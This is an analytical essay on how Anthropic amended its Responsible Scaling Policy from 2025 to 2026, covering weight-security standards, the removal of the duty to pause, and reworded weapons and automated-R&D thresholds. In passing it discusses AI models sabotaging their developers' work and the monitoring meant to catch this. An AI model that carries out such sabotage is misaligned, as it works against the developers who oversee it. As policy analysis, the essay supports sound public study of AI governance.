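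Greenblatt also disputed the threat models. On weapons, he pointed out that people might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread widely and become more dangerous as others learned to get more out of it. Anthropic's reason depends on theft being unlikely, since according to its own report, stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" it most wants to prevent. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely but doesn't limit the damage, because a single thief could make the model available to thousands of people.

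Greenblatt thought the argument about AI research was even weaker. A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job could speed up the work of whoever steals it, including a less careful developer. Anthropic also had no standard between ASL-3 and ASL-4, so the narrowed standard would have to protect every model up to the next threshold, which for research was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Greenblatt's argument is stronger here, because Anthropic's explanation covers sabotage by the model but not these concerns about theft.

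He was less worried about the immediate danger. He had some sympathy for the view that theft matters less for the weapons threshold, did not think a period of weaker security for Opus 4 was a very big deal, and said that most other companies had worse policies. His main worry was how little outsiders could see. He added that staff often judge security by asking themselves how easily they could steal the weights, and that they lose this simple way to notice problems if the standard no longer has to stop them.

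### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. The model had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tests related to biological weapons, including tasks on acquiring a virus, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read what users type and what Claude writes and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, including a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would make a theft slow and easy to spot.

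Anthropic described the activation as a precaution, because it was still testing whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, sounded more worried. *Obsolete* quotes him telling *Time* magazine that a user could try to make something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

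Anthropic deserves credit for starting work on the ASL-3 safeguards before it had a model that required them. By launch day, though, its own policy made them compulsory, even if the word "precautionary" can suggest a free choice. Anthropic wrote in its activation report that it "could not rule out the need for" ASL-3, and under the policy that doubt was enough to require the safeguards, whatever further testing might find. It therefore mattered which version of the standard was in force.

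### Could Anthropic have met the old standard?

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, since it was otherwise hard to see why the company would change the text. If so, Anthropic might have been out of compliance for a time before 14 May.

Establishing this would require knowing when Amodei and the RSO concluded that they could not rule out the weapons threshold. If they did so before 14 May, version 2.1 applied from that day, and Anthropic needed either the full standard or interim measures that gave the same assurance. One would also need an assessment of Anthropic's security against the old footnote, the number of employees with access to the relevant systems, and any interim plan the officers sent to the Board and the Trust.

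Anthropic included none of this in its activation announcement or in the accompanying report. The report quotes version 2.2 of the policy and assesses the company's security against it. It says that 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the policy's expected range of 5–10%, that third-party audits of an early design had produced "important suggestions", and that the company was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. In the announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving its protection against "more sophisticated insider threats". This shows that work on the insiders excluded by the amendment was unfinished, but not that the finished part fell short of "most insider risk", a phrase vague enough that competent auditors could disagree about it.

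In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of security measures it intended to adopt for ASL-3. It planned to end permanent, high-level access to the weights, set up an insider threat programme and stage mock attacks by insiders. By May 2025 it had introduced a second approval requirement and expiring permissions. Its published account covers only some of the new controls, so outsiders can't tell which of the other plans it had carried out.

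Greenblatt himself suggested ways Anthropic could have stayed compliant. It might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, or it might have found a gap in a late security review and covered it until the amendment took effect. The officers may also have reached their decision about Opus 4 only after 14 May, though that would have left them just eight days before release. Another possible explanation is that activating ASL-3 required staff to write a formal report showing that they met each part of the standard, and they found a footnote too vague to certify.

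Even on that account, Anthropic chose to resolve the vagueness by excluding people from the standard's scope, when it could have defined "most insider risk" more precisely and kept staff with access in scope. The timing is therefore good evidence that the coming activation prompted the amendment. Given the timing, it is also more likely than not that Anthropic was unable or unwilling to certify the old standard for long-term use. The timing is much weaker evidence that Anthropic ever broke the policy.

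It is weaker still as evidence that the amendment avoided a pause. If Anthropic had failed the old standard, it could still have used interim measures for Opus 4. Anthropic has not said whether, in May 2025, it was training an equally capable model whose training it would have had to stop. The amendment certainly removed a requirement that could have led to a pause, just as that requirement was about to apply.

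### The data-centre dispute

Six months later, the same footnote became central to an argument about people outside Anthropic. Anthropic runs Claude in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' machines hold copies of the weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that this put Anthropic in breach.

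Habryka reasoned from the standard's list of attackers, which includes "corporate espionage teams". If a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered such a team to take Claude's weights, the team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team with that access would succeed. He concluded that Anthropic wasn't highly protected against an attacker on its own list. He objected that the company's conduct didn't match its written policy, but he didn't consider that conduct especially reckless. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he had long thought Anthropic's security promises unrealistically ambitious.

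Two people at Anthropic gave different responses. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. According to Habryka, Clinton added in a brief follow-up that the May amendment dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky argued that the policy did not cover the scenario because version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, including people at a partner company, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency.

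Habryka replied that almost nobody else would read it that way. He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and they had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the numbers, saying most of the excluded people would be inside Anthropic.

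The policy's text partly supports both sides. The phrase "internal employees", which the footnote explains, is an odd way to describe staff at Amazon. But "insider risk" has a wider meaning in the security field, and the definition depends on a person's access to systems and doesn't mention their employer. Anthropic must also document how it meets the standard on a partner's premises, and it says that its partners must have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders. That fits Clinton's answer better than Karnofsky's first one, because there would be less reason to demand those protections if partners' staff were simply out of scope.

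Later in the exchange Karnofsky narrowed his reading. He wrote that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to systems. On this reading, the standard would after all cover a technician who could touch the machines but had no permission to use the weights. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he stressed that the judgment wasn't his to make. Habryka answered that his original charge then applied again, because most data-centre managers and executives would fall into the same group.

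Another participant pointed out that Amazon had designed its servers so that its own staff cannot read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had checked the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited time at a machine have long managed to break in, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on the extra protections data centres would need. Neither could settle the question without details of Anthropic's arrangements with its partners, which Clinton said he couldn't discuss.

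Anthropic did not change the policy's text during this dispute. It answered an accusation of noncompliance by interpreting a definition it had written six months earlier for a different purpose, and two of its people interpreted that definition slightly differently. Neither the RSO nor the CEO, whose judgment settles ambiguous wording, took part in the exchange. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point, and that the episode had made him doubt whether the policy should be so detailed. The footnote stayed the same until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

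## The February 2026 rewrite that removed the duty to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which removed both that threshold and the promise to pause when safeguards were late. Earlier amendments had moved a threshold or narrowed a standard but kept the duty to pause, so version 3.0 is Anthropic's largest amendment to the policy so far.

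### What AI R&D-4 would have required

Under version 2.2, doubt about whether a model had reached a capability threshold was enough to require that threshold's safeguards, as it had been for Opus 4. Growing doubt about Opus 4.6 therefore brought Anthropic closer to having to apply the AI R&D-4 safeguards, whether or not the model could do a researcher's job.

Those safeguards were the ASL-3 Security Standard, in place since May 2025, and a written argument about the remaining risks, which GovAI calls an "affirmative case". The rule that stopped training depended on the Security Standard, which Anthropic said it met. If Anthropic had failed to write a convincing case, its general promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards would have applied, but its own officers would have judged whether the case was convincing. It had also just published a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging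 its work, which probably included much of what the case needed. Crossing AI R&D-4 in February would therefore most likely have required Anthropic to do some difficult writing rather than pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that declaring a model past either of two thresholds would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. The thresholds were CBRN-4, which covered helping state weapons programmes, and AI R&D-5, which covered dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic had never fully specified the safeguards for them, but people generally took the policy to mean protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time, and he says the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years.

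### What replaced the duty

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It promises to promote its recommendations for the industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
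| Known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced attackers |
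| High-stakes sabotage by AI systems | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated R&D | Research into unusual security methods, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the CEO, and dangerous goals in the models themselves |

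Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need something close to Security Level 4 (SL4), on a scale from the research organisation RAND, for novel weapons and automated R&D. GovAI explains that this level protects model weights from theft by states and corresponds to the old policy's ASL-4 Security Standard. Anthropic therefore moved its next major security requirement from its own list to the industry's.

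GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund also point out that Anthropic's default has changed from strong future safeguards to weaker ones. Previously, it could lower its safeguards if its rivals had nothing similar. Now it will adopt stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead.

Version 3.0 merged the two old research thresholds into one, which keeps the old AI R&D-5 measure of two years of AI progress in one year. This ended the commitment to write an affirmative case for a model that could automate entry-level research, a document Anthropic might soon have had to publish. The new sabotage threshold partly fills the gap, since Anthropic says it expects to be able to make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out sabotage, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. Dropping the commitment comes closer than any other change in version 3.0 to rewriting a rule just before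 it applied, although it didn't remove a pause.

In the second of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had dropped the testing checkpoints based on Effective Compute. It had also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which had been under assessment but never had a formal threshold. He objected most to the fact that a model no longer had to pass anything before release. The RSO still approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, and Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. But Mowshowitz is right that the approval no longer depends on a required set of safeguards.

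Anthropic now relies on disclosure instead of a duty to pause. Every three to six months it has to publish a Risk Report on its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. The report has to explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from other companies' models. It sets its goals for better safeguards in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can revise.

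Under this system, Anthropic could publicly report that the danger was high and continue without pausing. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause nearly as strong a reaction as a broken promise to pause.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 lists two situations in which Anthropic would still delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that reach the automated R&D threshold.

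If Anthropic were in the lead and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, could make a strong argument for safety, it would delay until it matched them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

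These conditions don't cover a close race in which at least one company is careless. Suppose Anthropic develops a highly capable model without security that can withstand state attackers, while two rivals are a few months behind and one of them has weak safeguards. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed the model without adequate safeguards unless it used the footnote about unsafe rivals. The new text is therefore weaker in the situation Anthropic considers likely.

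Anthropic warns that even when one of the conditions seems to apply, it will often lack the information to be sure. Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as a way of signalling intentions and thinks its benefits and downsides are both "pretty low". He opposed a stricter rule that would make Anthropic pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were taking some precaution, because the rule could force the company into a damaging pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

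Anthropic also doesn't specify what it would do if it could no longer keep the ASL-3 protections it promises unconditionally. GovAI notes that it is unclear whether the company would pause even then.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

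Falling behind reckless rivals is a real danger, but version 2.2 already addressed it with an exception for cases where an unsafe rival had passed a threshold or was about to. As Mowshowitz argued in his first post, Anthropic is now willing to reach a threshold first, even if its own model adds more than a small risk. The danger justifies the old exception better than it justifies this wider permission.

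In its announcement, Anthropic also argued that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

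Ambiguous results weaken the thresholds much more as a way to persuade others than as a trigger for Anthropic's own safeguards. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results are poor evidence. When it couldn't tell whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, however, it applied them anyway and found the burden reasonable.

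Anthropic thought the political climate made the problem worse. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth, so the company couldn't count on them to require the same safeguards of everyone.

Anthropic's last reason was that the strongest safeguards might be beyond any one company. It cited a RAND report that found that SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. But Anthropic's industry recommendations mention SL4, and GovAI also matches the old ASL-4 standard to SL4. RAND's finding about SL5 therefore has little bearing on the level Anthropic would have needed next.

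Karnofsky's version of the argument is better. He thinks that to become robust to state-backed attackers in the time it was likely to have, Anthropic would have had to pause, potentially for years, or restrict its models so severely that the effect was similar. This is a serious reason to think the old policy was burdensome. But it also implies that the duty to pause would have worked as written, because the old policy required a pause if safeguards weren't ready, and Karnofsky expected that they wouldn't be.

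Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that kind of change much harder to detect than an open rewrite.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with *Time* magazine. He said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn. Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that if all of Anthropic's competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better. Under that condition, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment.

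Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, liked the policy's new emphasis on publishing risks and plans. But he took the rewrite as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models, and he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually without any one moment that sets off an alarm.

### The promises people had relied on

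Mowshowitz accepted much of Anthropic's reasoning about pauses. He didn't want the company to stop merely because it had once said it would, and he thanked it for announcing the change before breaking the old rule. But he objected that people had made important decisions because of Anthropic's promises, and that going back on them does harm even when it is the right thing to do. One harm is that other companies and governments will find it harder to trust Anthropic, or one another, in future agreements. He argued that if the commitment depended on what others did, Anthropic should have said so plainly from the start. He read the exception in version 2.2 as something for an emergency.

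He also thought Anthropic should stop using the word "commitment" for statements it can withdraw. He now reads the whole policy as a statement of intent that people should believe only as far as they trust the company's leaders.

Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw a pattern in Anthropic employees' reassurances. In 2022 they had cited the company's commitment to not pushing forward the frontier of AI capabilities as a reason for him to worry less. When that commitment no longer held, they pointed to the RSP instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to regulation.

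Much of the argument on LessWrong was about whether Anthropic's staff had presented the commitment as unconditional. Oliver Habryka said that employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Some said they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't. He added that Karnofsky had always described the policy to him as weaker than that.

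Habryka's main public evidence was an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. A critic had complained that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the policy's commitment to pause, and accused the critic of not having read it. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger maintained that he had only been describing the policy's conditions, and had never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't change them.

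Hubinger's distinction holds if read literally. The critic had asked what the conditions were, and Hubinger described the text correctly. But someone deciding whether to join Anthropic, or whether to press for a law, would have cared much more about whether the conditions would last, and Hubinger's tone gave no hint that they might not.

Habryka's strongest support comes from inside Anthropic. Drake Thomas, an employee who thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, agreed that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, gave a "much more ironclad" impression than the new policy. He called this poor judgement and counted himself among those at fault. He also thought the Hubinger exchange was a bad example of it. Karnofsky similarly conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

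So at least some staff did describe the duty as firmer than the amendment clause allowed. It is harder to establish how many people relied on those descriptions. Karnofsky told critics that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and outsiders can check little of what was said in private conversations.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky wanted people to judge each change to a policy on its merits, and didn't accept that loosening one is dishonourable in itself. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and had always expected the first version to change. He hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards faster, give regulators tested practices to copy, and produce more agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause by one company had never been a core goal of his.

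His most important argument is about honesty inside the company. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, it would greatly damage itself for little visible public benefit. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked these abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he expected its reports to be more honest once an unwelcome conclusion no longer led to a pause.

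This is unusual testimony because Karnofsky advised on the policy every day and is describing a weakness in his own employer's judgment. It supports removing a penalty that discouraged honest answers, but it equally supports taking the decision away from the people under pressure, for example by having outsiders judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did little of that in version 3.0, which made outside review compulsory only for reports that cover a highly capable model and leave out important information, though Anthropic said it was already running trials of outside review. Karnofsky says that few organisations are both qualified and independent enough, and that a bad review would be hard to rebut without revealing secrets.

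The LessWrong user aysja drew a harsher conclusion, which Mowshowitz repeats: if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed.

Critics also asked why Anthropic hadn't kept the promise until the last possible moment, in case the safeguards worked out. Karnofsky answered that the old requirements were distorting the company's daily work. The goal of blocking jailbreaks under ASL-3 had been ambitious but achievable, and had led many teams to cooperate. ASL-3 security had worked less well because staff disagreed about whether it required something achievable but not very ambitious or something ambitious but unrealistic. The next level seemed so far out of reach that the company could only choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements that might never add up to compliance. He also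 thought that dropping the promise at the last minute would signal to other companies that they could scrap such policies as soon as they became inconvenient.

He may be right about the message, but if Anthropic had made the change late, the public would at least have known which model triggered it and which safeguards were missing. By acting early, Anthropic avoided having to say that a particular model had reached a threshold the company wasn't ready for.

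Karnofsky still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, and has a private document describing them. In the political environment of early 2026, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look deluded and to help its rivals raise money and recruit. He didn't believe a policy like this would make any leading AI company pause for long on its own.

GovAI's Williams and Freund moved closer to Karnofsky's view over time. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They softened partly because they had already doubted that the company would pause. As they saw it, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because the exception would have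 tempted Anthropic to argue that its share of the risk was small even when it wasn't.

They still had several objections. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might now weaken theirs without adding anything like Risk Reports. Anthropic would mostly be evaluating its own work. It could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the Board to approve the release of very capable models. And if collective action was the problem, Anthropic's own reasoning implied that it should have done more to get stronger regulation. In their view, whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

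### The two weeks in February

Anthropic could not have written version 3.0 from scratch in response to its findings about Opus 4.6. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Thomas recalled that a wide group of staff could see early discussion of it in January 2025, and that even more staff could see near-final drafts for at least three months before the release. Both men work for Anthropic, but colleagues who had seen the drafts could easily have contradicted them.

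The final decision may have come much later than the drafts. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the Board approved the changes only "very recently", without giving a date. The statement about Opus 4.6 could therefore have affected when Anthropic adopted the text, or a late detail such as the merging of the research thresholds. Anthropic has not published dated drafts or Board minutes, which would help to settle this.

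The overlap may also have influenced the decision on Opus 4.6. Amodei and the RSO had to judge the model against AI R&D-4 while a replacement for the policy was nearly ready, and they also had to propose that replacement to the Board. They had some reason to avoid declaring a threshold crossed days before abolishing it. But the stakes were low, because crossing it would have required a written case rather than a pause, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure concerns the higher thresholds.

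Those higher thresholds explain the rewrite better than Opus 4.6 does. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before" it reached them, which its leaders thought might happen within two years. It foresaw having to pause, didn't want to, and spent about a year preparing to remove the obligation.

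## How two capability thresholds were reworded between April and July 2026

Once version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic no longer had to pause when a model crossed a threshold and the safeguards were late. The thresholds still affected what the company had to admit in its Risk Reports and, in a few situations, whether it had to delay. Over the next five months, Anthropic reworded two of the four thresholds. It changed the one for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) in version 3.3 (26 May 2026) and the one for automated R&D in versions 3.1 (2 April) and 3.4 (8 July). The definitions of the other two stayed the same, though Anthropic renamed the one for sabotage by AI systems.

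The rewording made both thresholds harder to reach in some cases. The timing of the weapons change looks worse, because two weeks later Anthropic released a model that would probably have met the earlier wording.

### From helping a weapons team to replacing a specialist

The earlier wording of CB-2 dates from version 3.0 and is unchanged in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). The current wording below is from version 3.4, in which Anthropic records no change to this threshold after version 3.3.

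| | Before version 3.3 | Since version 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" threat actors make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons |
| Who is using it | Threat actors, for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes |
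| How much of the work | Not specified | All of it, from designing the agent to spreading it |
| Compared with what | Not specified | A world with only the best AI models of 2023, in which the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Possible damage | "Far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The changes in the first and third rows make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a team has plenty of money and several recent PhDs but no leading specialist. Model A halves the time the team needs to design an agent, but the team still can't turn the design into a working weapon without hiring one. If the weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19, Model A arguably gives significant help and crosses the earlier threshold. It can't cross the current one, because the team still needs a specialist.

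The last row shows the opposite. Model B lets the same team do everything without a specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19. It crosses the current threshold but would not have crossed the earlier one. It is less clear whether the change to the team makes the threshold easier or harder to reach. A richer team can do more with the same model, but recent PhDs know less than the experts in the earlier example, so the model has to supply more knowledge.

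Version 3.3 therefore strengthened the policy for some models and weakened it for others. Model A is enough to make it a weakening change.

Anthropic had used a similar idea before. The CBRN-4 threshold of March 2025, with its comparison to a world-class weapons team, was closer to replacing expertise than to giving "significant help". A sympathetic reader could see version 3.3 as a return to that idea after February's vaguer wording. But until February, Anthropic also had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, and version 3.3 didn't restore that rule.

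Anthropic explained briefly on its website that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", without saying what was wrong with the earlier wording. A better defence would be that "significantly help" is a vague test, because a good textbook also helps a weapons team. If a shortage of specialists is the main barrier to novel weapons, a model becomes much more dangerous when it removes that shortage. Anthropic later took this position when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, calling rare expert talent the limiting factor.

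The weakness of this defence is that the danger can rise a lot before a model can replace any specialist. A state programme that already employs one leading specialist doesn't need a second if a model lets the first do three times as much. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected to narrowing the threshold to models that substitute for scarce expertise. He was otherwise fairly positive about the August 2026 report he was reviewing, and thought the new wording of the automated R&D threshold was harder to parse but fine.

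### Would Mythos 5 have met the earlier wording?

On 9 June 2026, fourteen days after version 3.3 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". (Uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone.) Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model didn't cross CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

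The first half of that finding is very close to the earlier threshold, since "significantly uplift" and "significantly help" mean nearly the same thing. Well-resourced actors would have counted too, because the earlier text covered threat actors in general and gave moderately resourced teams only as an example. The safeguards on Fable 5 wouldn't have affected whether it met the threshold, which describes what a model can do.

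Two parts of the earlier wording are harder to match to Anthropic's summary of the uplift. The earlier text mentioned both making and using a weapon, but in its summary Anthropic didn't separate the two or say how destructive the weapons might be. It could have argued that Mythos 5 helped with weapons on the scale of COVID-19 but not with anything far worse, in which case the earlier threshold would not have been crossed.

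Mythos 5 would most likely have met the earlier wording. This is an inference from the close match between the two phrases, since Anthropic was applying the new text by then. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said again in its August Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold.

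The rewording also changed how much Anthropic's own tests can prove. In the Mythos 5 card, the automated tests for CB-2 cover designing RNA sequences and predicting how well virus shells package their contents. A very good score on either would be fairly direct evidence that a model can significantly help a weapons team, but much weaker evidence that it can replace a specialist from start to finish, because each test covers only a small piece of the job. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1 decision, highlights Anthropic's dependence on tests that need a lot of human labour. Anthropic had already complained in February that such tests are slow.

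When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it again judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but still held that judgment "with some uncertainty". Under version 2.2, similar doubt about CBRN-4 might have required safeguards that Anthropic didn't have, and so forced a pause. The February rewrite had already removed that possibility, so by May there was no automatic pause for version 3.3 to avoid.

By 26 May, someone who worked on the amendment probably knew roughly how Anthropic's next models were doing. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model at various points in training, so staff could have tested Mythos 5's biology skills well before its release. It also published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, which included a new CB-2 test. Test results therefore probably influenced the new wording, though staff could have acted honestly if the results showed them that "significantly help" was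 a poor description of what worried them. For version 3.0, employees could point to drafts that were months old. Similar evidence for version 3.3 would make the timing look much less suspicious.

### The automated R&D threshold in three versions

In version 3.0, Anthropic set this threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic said it meant faster improvement in capabilities.

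The choice matters because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. A model would therefore probably double productivity before it doubled progress. Anthropic chose the reading based on progress, which is harder to satisfy and was also the more natural reading of the original words.

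| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing staff | No separate test | Models could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five | Same as 3.1 |
| Speeding up progress | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI | The rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without such help |
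| The part AI plays | Stated only as the model's ability | It is plausible that automation substantially explains the doubling | Same as 3.1 |
| What would happen next | No separate test | If the trend continues, it "could" lead to even greater acceleration | If the trend continues, this "seems likely" |

A model can reach the threshold by either replacing staff or speeding up progress, so adding the staff test in version 3.1 could only have made the threshold easier to reach. On its website, Anthropic called the version 3.1 changes minor and said they didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged that the rewording involved "some substantive changes" to match its underlying intent. The changelog is more accurate, because Anthropic also replaced a fixed historical period with an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

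### What it means to double the rate of progress

In Anthropic's example of the test, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. Multiplying these gains gives a ninefold "effective scaleup".

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. The second year multiplies what the first produced, so the result is 9 × 9, or 81, rather than 18. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale by *g*, a year at double the rate multiplies it by *g*².

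The figure of nine is only an example, and Anthropic's estimate for the older AI R&D-5 threshold was about 35. The bar depends heavily on what counts as normal, and Anthropic doesn't estimate either baseline in version 3.4. Even an outsider who knew how fast Anthropic's models had improved couldn't tell from the policy whether the company had crossed the threshold.

### A year in which AI helps but everything else slows down

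Version 3.4's rewording was mainly meant to address a case in which AI tools make research much more productive, but overall progress is no faster than before because chips have become scarce and human researchers are running out of easy ideas. Without the tools, progress would be much slower.

The numbers in this table are invented, apart from the ninefold baseline that Anthropic uses in its example.

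| | Growth in computing power | Gain from algorithms | Effective scaleup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fastest sustained period before AI helped much | 3× | 3× | 9× |
| This year, if AI had not helped | 1.5× | 2× | 3× |
| This year, with AI's help | 1.5× | 6× | 9× |

Under version 3.1, Anthropic compares this year's progress with the threefold scaleup it would have expected without AI. Doubling that rate gives a ninefold scaleup (3 × 3), which matches the actual figure, so this year's progress passes the rate test. AI is plainly responsible for the difference. The trend could also lead to more acceleration if AI's contribution keeps growing, and version 3.1 required only that it "could".

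Under version 3.4, progress in the same year must also be double the fastest sustained rate without AI's help. That rate was ninefold a year, so doubling it would take an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. A ninefold gain falls far short and does not cross the threshold.

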